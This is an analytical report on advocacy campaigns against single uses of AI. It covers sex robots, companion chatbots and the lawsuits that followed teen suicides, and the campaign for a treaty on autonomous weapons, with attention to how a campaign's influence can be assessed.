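# What campaigns against single AI applications have actually achieved

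## Campaigns against one use of AI, and how to judge what they achieved

A single-application campaign is organised advocacy to ban or restrict one use of artificial intelligence (AI), such as weapons that pick their own targets or police cameras that recognise faces. It does not oppose other uses of AI. Its supporters may use AI at work, and some of them build it. A campaign against the technology as a whole asks for much more, for instance that companies stop developing powerful AI systems, whatever their purpose.

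An objection to a use is also different from a complaint about quality. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, compared 43 disputes over AI systems and found that some critics of surveillance and military systems object to the use itself, however well the system performs. Engineers can answer a complaint about errors by fixing them, but a more accurate system does not satisfy someone who opposes any police use of face matching. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, a study of 40 campaigns, call the two remedies repair and abandonment. The new laws in their cases all restricted the use of a system but not its development.

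Seven campaigns have left enough of a record to study. Opponents of sex robots, human-like machines sold for sex, argue that the robots teach buyers to treat women as objects. A coalition of non-governmental organisations wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Employees of technology companies, and sometimes the companies themselves, have refused to supply AI to armed forces. In the United States, civil liberties groups have asked city councils to ban police use of facial recognition. European digital-rights groups have sought a similar ban from the European Union, above all on cameras that identify people as they pass. Community organisers have fought predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. Survivors of fake sexual images and their allies want to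 end nudify apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

Some older research suggests that a narrow demand helps. The sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and found that groups with a single issue did better than groups with several. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) reviews later reanalyses of Gamson's data. One team again found that successful groups tended to have specific, limited goals. Jack Goldstone, however, found that a group's organisation and tactics made no difference and that national crises set the timing of success. The advantage of a narrow demand is plausible but far from established. It may also be smaller in some fields than in others. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) lists military matters among the policies that movements find hardest to change.

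### Terms

The same few terms recur in all seven cases. A suburban quarrel over petrol leaf blowers can illustrate them.

A *ban* is a binding rule that forbids a use with no end date, as when a town council outlaws petrol leaf blowers. A *moratorium* is a halt that is temporary or lasts until stated conditions are met, as when the council suspends use of the blowers until it has a noise study. A *carve-out* is an exception written into a rule that lets some users or purposes continue, such as an exemption for the golf course. A *workaround* is continued use that complies with the rule's wording or escapes its enforcement, as when a homeowner asks the exempt golf-course crew to clear his drive. *Displacement* is the return of the same function under another name, product, agency or technique, as when shops start to sell a petrol "garden vacuum" that also blows. *Backlash* is organised or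 political reaction that weakens, repeals or prevents a restriction, as when landscapers persuade the state legislature to take away the town's power over garden tools.

*Framing* is the account a campaign gives the public and officials of what is wrong with a use of technology. The same blower can be a noise problem, a pollution problem or a danger to the worker who carries it. The *venue* is the body from which the campaign seeks a rule, and the neighbours could try the council, a court or the hardware chain that sells the machines. A frame that suits one audience can fail with another. In an example from Amenta and colleagues, the Townsend Plan, an American pension movement of the 1930s, recruited elderly members with a call for $200 a month. Opponents then used that figure to turn the public against the more modest bills the movement actually sponsored.

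### Six questions to put to each campaign

Bosi and Uba (2021) observe that research on what social movements achieve has grown and improved since 2009. *Methods, movements, and outcomes* (2000) explains that researchers have to define an outcome and then defend the claim that the movement caused it.

Gamson counted a group as successful if its opponents accepted it as a legitimate spokesman or if the people it spoke for gained new advantages. Later scholars have mostly stopped using "success" as their measure, for reasons that Amenta and colleagues lay out. A group can win a great deal without reaching its stated goal, and sometimes reaching the goal changes very little. A group can also leave its own side worse off by provoking repression. Giugni adds that members of the same movement often disagree about its goal. Scholars now tend to look for influence at each stage of the policy process: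 getting an issue onto the agenda, shaping a bill's content, passing the bill, and carrying it out. Six questions adapt that approach to AI, where companies make many of the important decisions.

1. Did the use become a public issue? Press coverage, hearings and parliamentary debates count. Protest has its greatest influence at this early stage, according to Amenta and colleagues, so a yes here is weak evidence of anything further.
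2. Did firms or governments make promises? A promise is cheap, and whoever made it can take it back, but critics can later hold its maker to it.
3. Did anybody with the power to do so adopt a binding rule? A statute, a court order or a treaty counts. A company's published principles do not.
4. How much of the original demand did the rule contain? Carve-outs enter the account at this point, and so does a moratorium passed in answer to a call for a ban.
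5. Did practice change? In Idaho, disabled people whose care budgets a state formula had cut won a replacement of the formula in 2017. Pi and colleagues found that the state had still not fully carried it out in 2026.
6. Did the change last? Johnson and colleagues describe abandoned systems that reappear elsewhere as new products. Laws can also decay. Steve Teles and Mark Schmitt, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, contrast American airline deregulation, which held against strong early opposition, with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which unravelled bit by bit.

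Campaigns do not necessarily achieve these results in order. Practice can change without a new rule. For example, the chatbot company Character.AI restricted minors' access to its chats after press scrutiny and pressure from regulators, before any of the individual lawsuits against it had ended. A strong rule can also be enacted without the police or vendors changing what they do.

### The counterfactual problem

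Answering the six questions establishes what happened but not why. Suppose a police force buys software, activists petition against it, and a year later the force cancels the contract. The activists will say that they won. Whether they did depends on what the force would have done without the petition, which nobody can observe. The same sequence of events fits several explanations. The software may have worked so badly that the force would have dropped it anyway. A newspaper may have exposed a wrongful arrest, and the city may have acted to end the scandal. Or the activists may have brought the reporter to that story, in which case the campaign and the scandal both contributed to the cancellation.

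Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a set of short case studies of protests against earlier technologies, expresses a campaign's influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(outcome, given the campaign) − P(outcome, given no campaign)

A reader's comment on *Efficacy of AI Activism* warned against assuming that a campaign made an outcome certain just because the outcome happened. If a law had a 40% chance of passing without a campaign and a 55% chance with one, the campaign added 15 percentage points. Someone who treats the law's passage as having been certain will credit the campaign with 60 points, four times the true figure. And if the campaign didn't put off anyone who would otherwise have voted for the law, then in 40 of every 55 cases in which the law passes, it would have passed anyway.

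Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist, drew the problem as three overlapping circles: what a movement demanded, everything its actions caused, and everything outside events caused. Software that fails because of its own flaws belongs where the demand overlaps only with outside events. A law that needed both a scandal and a campaign that had a draft ready belongs where all three circles overlap. Real cases are hard to place even when they look easy. In 1995 Shell announced a plan to destroy the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace called for a boycott, Shell's sales fell within days, and the company gave up the plan. Giugni, who reproduces Tilly's circles, still would not rule out that a third party, perhaps a politician, had stepped in.

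*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough count of how often causes overlap when governments decide against automated systems. It identifies 61 systems that agencies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or ruled out in advance. In 31 cases the agency doubted that the system was effective. Criticism or protest from civil society played a part in 26, critical press investigation in 24 and legal action in 19. Including smaller categories, the total is 147 reasons, or about 2.4 per decision. These counts show which pressures were present, but not which would have been enough alone. The most common one, doubt about effectiveness, can arise without a campaign.

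Four kinds of evidence help to narrow the possibilities. Timing is the easiest to check. Harrison looks at two experiments in spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. Harvard's project, SCoPEx, put a test flight in Sweden on hold about a month after Swedish environmental groups and the Indigenous Saami Council published a letter against it. Harrison puts the protest's influence at 30 to 60 percentage points. The team behind the British project, SPICE, postponed its experiment on 26 September 2011, and the main protest letter came out later the same day, too late to have caused the delay. Yet the team had acted partly because it expected opposition from such groups, which the order of events alone does not show.

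Statements by the people who made the decision are better evidence, though their motives may affect what they say. SPICE's principal scientist blamed the project's final cancellation on a conflict of interest over a patent application, so Harrison gives protest only 10 to 30 points. Harrison, who discloses having joined AI protests, made these personal estimates after two to four hours' reading on each case. Few of the organisations that Johnson and colleagues studied explained in public why they had abandoned a system. Those that did mostly cited harm, but the researchers suspect that shareholder pressure or financial forecasts sometimes lay behind the decision.

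Comparing places that had a campaign with places that had none comes closer to a test. But protest and public support go together, and Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, argues that ordinary observational studies cannot tell which produced which. Some studies get around this by using rain, which keeps protesters at home more or less at random. In one study that Dickens reviews, rain on the day of the conservative Tea Party rallies of 2009 cut the Republican vote share at a later election by about one percentage point. When the researchers tested 627 other dates, rain on almost none of them had so large an effect. Dickens, who discloses a donation to a group that organises AI protests, is 90% confident that protests work in some contexts. But that study measured votes, which are very different from a cancelled contract, and AI campaigns seldom offer a similar source of random variation.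 A city that had a campaign can still be compared with one that had none, but campaigners organise where they expect to be heard, so the two cities probably differed from the start.

The remaining source of evidence is internal records. Amenta and colleagues argue that a convincing historical case has to show that the movement changed leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes that carried it, or the speed or manner of its implementation. Scholars usually need documents from the time to show this. For a police contract, these would be the emails and purchasing memos from before and after the petition. Public-records requests can obtain some of them, often incompletely, but mostly don't cover private companies.

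Writers on advocacy disagree about how rigorous this kind of evaluation can be. Teles and Schmitt regard it as a matter of trained judgment, because cause and effect in politics are too unclear for the methods that work on a job-training scheme. A reply in the same magazine rejected that conclusion. In the AI cases, the evidence will usually support a claim that a campaign contributed to an outcome, but rarely a claim that it decided the outcome by itself.

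### The selection problem

Well-known campaigns are a poor sample of all campaigns, because winning helps make a campaign well known. Judging by them alone would lead a reader to greatly overestimate what protest achieves. A review by Amenta and colleagues of 45 journal articles, covering 54 movements or movement organisations, shows this bias. Of the 24 analyses of the three most prominent American movements (labour, Black civil rights and feminism), 3 (12.5%) found weak or no influence. Of the 30 analyses of all the other movements, 13 (43%) found weak, no or negative influence.

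Collections of AI cases have the same defect. Johnson and colleagues found that 24 of the 40 algorithms they studied had been abandoned, but 60% is not a success rate, because they chose cases with plenty of public documentation and counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it, even if others still used it. Redden and colleagues looked only for cancelled systems, so their 61 cases contain no campaign that failed outright. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that their sources favour disputes that reached the press or the courts. Harrison picked only technologies that had drawn protests. The seven AI campaigns, too, are ones that grew large enough to be documented, and petitions that ended within a month are missing. According to Teles and Schmitt, most advocacy efforts, including well-funded and well-designed ones, fail to reach even their modest goals. Their example is the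 American climate bill that never reached the Senate floor, while a health-care bill backed by a rather similar campaign became law in 2010.

Much of the surviving record also comes from the campaigns themselves, which need donors and volunteers and so have reason to announce victories. Teles and Schmitt observe that after any legislative success, several groups will each claim to have been decisive, although no such success is the work of one organisation. Statements by a campaign's opponents need the same care. The New York Police Department at first denied any institutional relationship with Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition, but reporters later showed that it had one. A campaign's report is still good evidence of what it demanded, when it acted and whom it met, because others can check those things, but its account of why its opponents gave way needs support from someone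 with less to gain.

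## Sex robots and companion chatbots

In September 2015 Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist of robotics at De Montfort University in Leicester, and Erik Billing of the University of Skövde in Sweden launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots. They hoped to stop sex robots before a market for them existed. They modelled the campaign on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In *The Asymmetrical ‘Relationship’*, a position paper of the same month, Richardson had asked whether roboticists should respond to sex robots in a similar way. The founders nonetheless declared their belief in the benefits of robots to society, in a statement quoted in Goldsmiths' *Campaign to ban sex robot research is "shortsighted"*.

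The press covered the campaign immediately. Hsu (2015), in *A Call to Ban Sex Robots*, reported on it for Discover magazine on 18 September and observed that robotics still fell short of the fantasy. David Levy, the best-known advocate of sex robots, had planned a conference on the subject in Malaysia for November, but the Malaysian authorities cancelled it within weeks of the campaign's launch. This appeared to be the campaign's first victory, though John Danaher, a legal scholar in Galway who writes about sex robots, doubted on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), that the campaign had caused the cancellation. The organisers later held the conference in London.

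### The analogy with prostitution

Richardson does not set out her argument formally, but the position paper contains four steps.

1. A man who buys sex attends only to his own wishes and treats the woman as a thing. Richardson quotes buyers from an interview study, one of whom compared it to "renting a girlfriend or wife".
2. He can do this only by suspending empathy, the ability to recognise and respond to what another person feels. Richardson follows the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen in linking a lack of empathy to crime and sexual abuse.
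3. The advocates of sex robots take this transaction as their model. Levy's book *Love and Sex with Robots* draws explicit parallels between paying a prostitute and buying a robot.
4. Designers build their ideas about sex and gender into their machines. Sex robots will therefore strengthen the habit of treating other people, above all women, as things.

Richardson accepts that a robot feels nothing. She expects harm to the women whom its owner and other men will later meet.

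Richardson's *Sex Robot Matters* (2017) adds an argument about property. Aristotle described a slave as a living tool. Richardson replies that slaves resisted and tools do not, so the description was always false and served to justify coercion. She thinks writers on robotics repeat the mistake when they speak of robots as slaves or propose rights for them, because both blur the line between people and property. In her account, the sex robot comes from the same confusion. The buyer of sex treats a person as something to purchase, and a manufacturer then makes a product to take that person's place. She concludes that if a practice is unethical between humans, it is unethical to extend it to machines.

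Richardson's argument against sex robots needs more support than she gives it. She says buying sex is wrong because of what it does to the person whose feelings the buyer ignores, but a machine has no feelings to ignore. Her argument therefore depends on how owners of robots will treat other people, which is a question of fact.

Levy predicted the opposite, that robots would draw some customers away from prostitutes. Richardson answers that vibrators, blow-up dolls and lifelike silicone dolls were already on sale and had not reduced demand for prostitution. The share of men who reported ever having paid for sex rose from 5.6% in 1990 to 8.8% in 2000, but we can't tell from those figures whether the rise would have been larger without the dolls. The internet also spread during that decade, and Richardson herself links it to the growth of the sex trade.

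### Replies from Devlin, Danaher and Hancock

Kate Devlin, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths, University of London, agreed that men had designed such machines for men, but she objected to the remedy in an article for her university, *In defence of sex machines*. She argued that designers start with a blank slate, so a robot need not be female or have a sex at all. She also thought that therapists might find uses for the machines, possibly even in treating sex offenders. Because the technology was young and its defaults were bad, she thought people should get involved in shaping it.

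*Should we campaign against sex robots?*, by Danaher, Earp and Sandberg, is the most thorough examination of the campaign. They first asked what the campaign wanted, because a total ban on something people use in private requires a much stronger case than design standards do. The campaign's website opposed the development of sex robots outright, but it also merely invited roboticists to examine their consciences. A single news report described Richardson as both calling for a ban and saying that people should just think about what it means to create the machines. They suspected, while admitting that this was speculation, that the ambiguity helped the campaign with the press, because the call for a ban attracted reporters and the campaign could retreat to the milder position when critics pressed it.

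Critics also disputed Richardson's account of prostitution. Research by the sociologist Teela Sanders and colleagues attributes violence to a minority of clients and finds respect between sex workers and their regular clients. Even if Richardson were right about the sex trade, that would not justify a ban, because customers often ignore the feelings of massage therapists and carpenters too, and nobody proposes to abolish those trades.

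Manufacturers do not have to follow Levy's book in modelling relations with robots on prostitution. The makers of an early sex robot called Roxxxy advertised a personality setting, "Frigid Farah", that showed reluctance when the user made advances. A regulator who worried about what men learned from this could forbid the setting and require every robot to signal consent. Whether robots would make their owners more aggressive is hard to predict, since studies of pornography and sexual violence have conflicting findings.

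Danaher and colleagues then compared the campaign with the one it had copied, against autonomous weapons. They argued that banning a weapon built to use lethal force directly prevents a grave harm, whereas banning sex robots would remove at most one of many influences on people's attitudes. Anders Sandberg, one of the three, had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, but wrote on an Oxford ethics blog that he would not sign a similar letter about sex robots. Richardson took this remark as the starting point for a conference talk, *Are Sex Robots as Bad as Killer Robots?*

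Eleanor Hancock criticised the campaign after having once worked with it and accepted its analogy. In *Should society accept sex robots?*, Hancock (2020) explains that her early research concerned women who sold sex on the street, whose clients did seem to lack empathy. She changed her mind after studying indoor and online prostitution. Escorts and webcam performers often sell conversation and sympathy, sometimes without any physical contact, and she argues that no machine of the time could have replaced them. This is a good answer to the claim that prostitution always reduces a woman to a body, but a weaker one to a worry about the buyer, who may enjoy an escort's sympathy and still think of her as a purchase. Like Richardson, Hancock also chooses examples that suit her argument.

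Neither side had good evidence on the main factual question, whether men who own such machines treat women worse as a result. Hancock cited Devlin's observation that communities of doll owners showed no sign of violence towards their dolls, but this doesn't show how the owners treat women. When an interviewer raised the question in 2021 on *Who's Afraid of Sex Robots?*, a podcast by the British women's rights group FiLiA, Richardson replied that her team was still researching it. She asked women whose partners had owned dolls to get in touch.

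In the same interview, she gave the argument a new basis. She said the harm was "buried in the very object itself", because the object represents a woman without any will of her own. This argument does not depend on data about how owners behave. Danaher had suggested in 2015 that the machines' symbolic meaning was a firmer basis for restrictions than their effects, but he thought it would justify restricting only a few of them, such as robots made for rape fantasies or shaped like children. Lawmakers in several countries have since acted on child-like dolls.

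### The coalition and the campaign's name

Most of the campaign's allies already opposed prostitution and pornography. Sometime after June 2018, they published an open letter to the European Union and the UK Parliament. Feminist Current's version, *open letter on the dangers of normalizing sex dolls & sex robots*, lists 24 organisations. They include Nordic Model Now!, which wants to criminalise buying sex but not selling it, and Collective Shout, an Australian group that opposes the sexualisation of women and girls. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American organisation, signed later and asked supporters to email Amazon's executives about removing sex dolls from the company's store.

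No AI company, professional body of roboticists, general digital-rights group or sex workers' organisation signed. A few academics who study technology signed as individuals. The alliance was narrower than the one against autonomous weapons, where AI researchers had signed a public letter. The campaign therefore had few allies who could speak to engineers as colleagues.

The Campaign Against Sex Robots' *Open Letter on the Dangers of Normalising Sex Dolls & Sex Robots* collected 5,038 signatures on Change.org. Its signatories asked for public consultations ahead of legislation, which is much less than a ban. No law on adult sex robots followed in Britain or the EU.

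By 2021 the campaign had settled on its aim, which was to abolish sex robots in the form of women and girls. It had extended the demand to dolls, since Richardson now regarded a sex robot as a doll with some technology added. The FiLiA interviewer, herself a campaigner against the sex trade, asked whether the law should prohibit development, production, marketing or purchase. Richardson said her group had discussed this a lot, but she did not choose one. Pressed on whether the issue was a distraction from women who were already suffering, she answered that campaigners had to act while most people had not made up their minds. This is the usual argument for early action, and a reasonable one, but acting early also leaves a campaign with little evidence of harm and not much of an industry to regulate.

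The campaign also changed its name, at least for a time. In May 2022, when Richardson gave the talk *Sex Robots* (2022) at the Oxford Internet Institute, her hosts introduced her as founder of the "Campaign Against Porn Robots (formerly Sex)". That December, she questioned the word "sex" in *The end of sex robots, porn robots and representational technologies* (2022). According to Bindel's summary in *The disturbing allure of sex robots* (2025), Richardson reasons that sex requires another person, so a man cannot have it with a doll. In June 2026, the Campaign Against Sex Robots' *who are we* page still used the original name. It also still described Richardson's next book on the subject as nearly finished, eight months after Bindel's review of the book appeared.

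### Houston, Congress and child-like dolls

No country appears to have passed a law that specifically bans sex robots made to look like adults. Some countries forbid sex toys in general under obscenity laws, which would presumably cover robots too, but those laws did not result from the campaign against sex robots, which began in 2015. Few lawmakers have had to decide how to classify sex with a robot, but Suk Gersen (2019) argued in *Sex Lex Machina* that the scope for regulation depends on whether they treat it as masturbation, an intimate relationship or sexual contact without consent.

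Campaigns against sex robots came closest to a victory in Houston, where a Canadian company, KinkySDollS, planned to open what the press called a robot brothel in 2018. On 3 October the city council voted unanimously to extend its rules on adult arcades to "anthropomorphic devices". The extended rules bar customers from having sex with a doll or robot on the premises of a sexually oriented business. The company could still sell the dolls for use elsewhere, according to Global News' *Houston short circuits Canadian company’s plan to open robot brothel*.

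Elijah Rising, a local Christian group that fights prostitution and human trafficking, led the opposition, according to Texas Standard's *Robot-Brothel Debate Has Houstonians Questioning The Morality, Future Of Sex With Devices*. More than 13,000 people had signed the group's petition by the day of the vote, the Star-Telegram reported. One speaker at city hall quoted the Bible on marriage. Council member Greg Travis called the proposal "weird" and "gross" (Insurance Journal, 2018), although officials denied that they were legislating morality. Danaher and colleagues had foreseen that social conservatives might support a ban on sex robots for reasons that the campaign's feminist founders did not share.

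Richardson's university has claimed some of the credit. Britain assesses its universities partly on the influence of their research outside academia, and De Montfort University's submission, *The Ethics of Sex Robots and Harms to Women and Girls*, lists Elijah Rising as a group that used arguments Richardson had prepared. This is believable because the petition denies, as she does, that robots would reduce the exploitation of prostitutes. The university also says that the group closed down a brothel, but the business never opened. Houston had an ordinance that was easy to extend, a mayor who moved quickly and an organised local group that already opposed the sex trade. Richardson probably supplied some of the wording, but the council might well have voted the same way without it.

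In the US Congress, bills have targeted sex dolls that look like children. Dan Donovan, a Republican from New York, introduced the CREEPER Act in December 2017 to ban their importation and interstate sale. The House of Representatives passed it by voice vote on 13 June 2018, with 33 co-sponsors, nearly all of them Republicans (The Washington Times, 2018), but the Senate did not pass it. Vern Buchanan reintroduced the bill in the House in September 2020. *CREEPER Act 2.0* (2023), introduced that April, would also have made it a crime to own such a doll. Neither it nor *CREEPER Act 2.0* (2025) got past referral to committee, and as of June 2026 the United States had no federal ban.

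Other legislatures have outlawed child-like sex dolls. Florida did so in 2019. Australia made possession a crime the same year, and Germany did so in 2021. Since 2017, British courts have convicted men for importing such dolls, under an 1876 customs law that bans the import of obscene articles.

The case for these measures came mainly from child protection. The National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, a British charity, called for a tougher law in 2017 after border officers had seized more than a hundred of the dolls. Supporters of a ban feared that the dolls would encourage men to abuse real children, an argument that did not rely on a theory of prostitution. The Campaign Against Sex Robots backed the CREEPER Act, but the bill already had a sponsor, Donovan, when Richardson assisted it. De Montfort University reports that he asked her for written evidence. These laws did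 not advance the campaign's particular demand, an end to machines in the form of adult women.

### What the manufacturers sold

The sex robots that campaigners feared have hardly appeared. Richardson herself conceded in *Sex Robot Matters* that "in reality there are really no sex robots", only dolls with a few motors and voice programs. In 2020 Hancock could find no genuine sex robot on the market, a year after Suk Gersen opened an essay by announcing that they were here. The famous example, Harmony, from the American doll maker RealDoll, was still only an animatronic head, and the company earned far more from ordinary dolls. In 2021 Richardson again said that the robots were not widespread. At the start of 2025 Realbotix, which grew out of RealDoll, exhibited a full-sized humanoid priced at about $175,000 and marketed it as a companion.

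The campaign can't take much credit for how few sex robots exist. It had won no rule against building or selling an adult sex robot. High prices and the difficulty of making a machine that walks, talks and can safely touch people are enough to explain why there are so few. Richardson believes the publicity made sex dolls more acceptable, because doll makers relabelled their goods as robots and reporters took an interest. If that is right, the campaign may have helped to sell dolls by keeping sex robots in the news for years.

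### Companion chatbots and the parents' lawsuits

Intimate relationships with machines reached a mass market through companion chatbots, which have no bodies. A companion chatbot is a program that keeps up a continuing conversation with its user as a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character, and it needs only a phone. Character.AI, which lets users talk to characters they have invented or borrowed, had around 20 million monthly users in 2025. Opponents of sex robots noticed the change. In *The threat ‘porn tech’ poses to our shared humanity*, Esther (2026) was speaking as policy adviser to Nordic Model Now! at a February event titled "From ‘sex’ robots to AI girlfriends". By then, other people had won the main restrictions on chatbots by raising concerns about children.

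In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of intense and sometimes sexual conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She argued that the company had released a defective product without warning families. Character.AI replied that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Two families in Texas had also sued Character.AI in December 2024.

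In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant and was not sold as a companion. In September the parents of Juliana Peralta, who had died at 13 in Colorado, sued Character.AI. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

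California passed the first state law with detailed safety rules for companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. They must also have a procedure for handling conversations about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to keep sexually explicit images from them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages.

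Garcia testified for the bill, and its author, Senator Steve Padilla, cited her son's death in arguing for it. Some children's advocates wanted much stricter limits. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a second bill, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots could not foreseeably encourage self-harm or other listed dangers. He objected that it might amount to a total ban for minors. California therefore regulated how companies offer companion chatbots to children but still allowed them to do so.

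Character.AI then went further than the law required. On 29 October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and limit their daily chat time until then. The company attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into several chatbot makers in September, and two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. Congress has moved more slowly. In June 2026 the House passed a broader package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117, but *Kids’ safety package wins House approval* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, described its chances of clearing both chambers as dim. Advocates for children's safety had also criticised the package.

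Advocacy deserves part of the credit for the California law and for Character.AI's decision, though nobody can measure exactly how much. The Tech Justice Law Project, a non-profit, helped bring both the Garcia and Raine cases. The parents spoke to reporters and testified to legislators, and the company cited news reports and official questions that drew heavily on their accounts. The lawsuits also came before both the law and the decision. But several state attorneys general had their own reasons to act after years of disputes over social media, and a company facing damages claims might have restricted minors on its lawyers' advice alone. The Campaign Against Sex Robots played no visible part, although it had warned about relationships with machines since 2015.

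## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Richardson took as her model, had copied the campaign that won a 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Governments first tried to deal with mines through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The CCW's parties decide by consensus, and in the mid-1990s they could agree only on stricter limits for mines. The governments that wanted a ban then negotiated one among themselves.

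Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) describes how governments agreed to ban antipersonnel landmines. In October 1996, 75 governments met in Ottawa, and the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Only states committed to a ban could take a full part in the final talks, but others could observe. A two-thirds majority could settle disputes over the text, so no single state could block it, though no vote was needed. In December 1997, 121 states signed. By 2022 governments had destroyed more than 55 million mines and the yearly number of new victims had fallen significantly, although China, Russia and the United States had not joined. Norway used the same method against cluster munitions after a CCW conference failed to act on them in 2006. The first meeting took place in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a treaty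 15 months later.

Treaties of this kind can also lose members. Several countries intended to withdraw from the landmine treaty when the UN General Assembly voted to promote it in December 2025, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

### From landmines to killer robots

The roboticist Noel Sharkey warned in a 2007 newspaper article against robots that decide for themselves to kill, and two years later he and three colleagues founded a committee to seek a ban. Jody Williams, who had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the landmine campaign she coordinated, joined the call for a ban in 2011. In 2012 seven non-governmental organisations met in New York and agreed to campaign together. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published a report, *Losing Humanity*, that same year. The campaign, Stop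 Killer Robots, launched in London in 2013. *The story so far*, the coalition's own timeline, puts its size in 2024 at over 250 organisations in more than 70 countries.

People who build AI supported the campaign. More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter for a ban in 2015, and the founders and directors of over 100 companies signed another in 2017. The public was sympathetic too. In an Ipsos poll of 26 countries released in 2019, more than three in five people opposed developing and using autonomous weapons.

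The campaign's main moral claim is that a weapon that attacks whenever its sensors match a stored profile violates human dignity by treating a person as a pattern of data, which the campaign calls digital dehumanisation. Campaigners also worry that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for a machine's mistakes. A court can try a soldier who shoots a prisoner, and perhaps the officer who gave the order, but when a machine picks the wrong target, the commander may not have foreseen the attack and the programmer may not have known about the battle. To meet both concerns, the campaign asks for *meaningful human control*, its standard for how much human judgment must remain in the use of force. The phrase is vague enough for many governments to accept, even if they disagree about whether an operator must approve each target or need only set the area and duration of an attack.

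In 2012 the campaign's founders wanted a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of all fully autonomous weapons. The campaign now asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that by their nature cannot be kept under meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest so that people keep control of them. A drone that searches a town for armed men would be banned, while a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles would probably stay legal under conditions. Navies already rely on such guns, so the new demand is more realistic, but it is harder to explain than the landmine treaty, which bans all use of the weapon.

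### The consensus rule

Consensus in the CCW means "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority", according to a 2005 UN legal opinion that Human Rights Watch quotes. The chair proposes a text and asks whether anyone objects, and an objection from any one of the 128 parties blocks the text. Delegations therefore keep removing whatever the most reluctant state won't accept, and that state has little reason to offer anything in return.

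The CCW was still a sensible place to start. Any rule that its parties adopt has the consent of the states that own the weapons, which the landmine treaty never had. The parties had also adopted a protocol in 1995 that banned blinding lasers before armies came to depend on them. China cited that protocol as a precedent in 2016, when it first called for new law on autonomous weapons.

The campaign got autonomous weapons onto the CCW's agenda in 2013, the year of its launch, when the parties agreed to begin talks. It does not deserve all of the credit, because UN human rights investigators had also raised the issue, one of them in 2010. But governments rarely take up a weapon that hardly exists unless someone presses them to.

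After that, progress was slow. Representatives of 87 states heard from 18 experts at the first meeting, in 2014. In 2016 the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts but had to cancel its first meeting for lack of money. By 2018, 26 states wanted a ban, and Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. The group recommended that it continue exploring options.

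The parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the one in December 2021 was the campaign's first real chance to win a mandate for negotiations. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than 100 states, said a binding instrument was urgently needed. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one. The conference told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", which placed no obligation on any state.

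Russia alone held up the next meeting, in March 2022, by refusing to adopt the agenda. It objected that its representatives could not travel to Geneva, and blamed this on the sanctions that followed its invasion of Ukraine. The experts lost two of their five days to the dispute and spent the other three in sessions with no official standing. In July, Russia and India tried to stop non-governmental organisations from commenting on the draft report, but the chair overruled them. Human Rights Watch concluded that year that states should negotiate elsewhere.

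### Votes in the General Assembly

In October 2022 Austria read a statement on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly on behalf of 70 states. The Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions are only recommendations. A draft goes first to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. The Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons each year since 2023.

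| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

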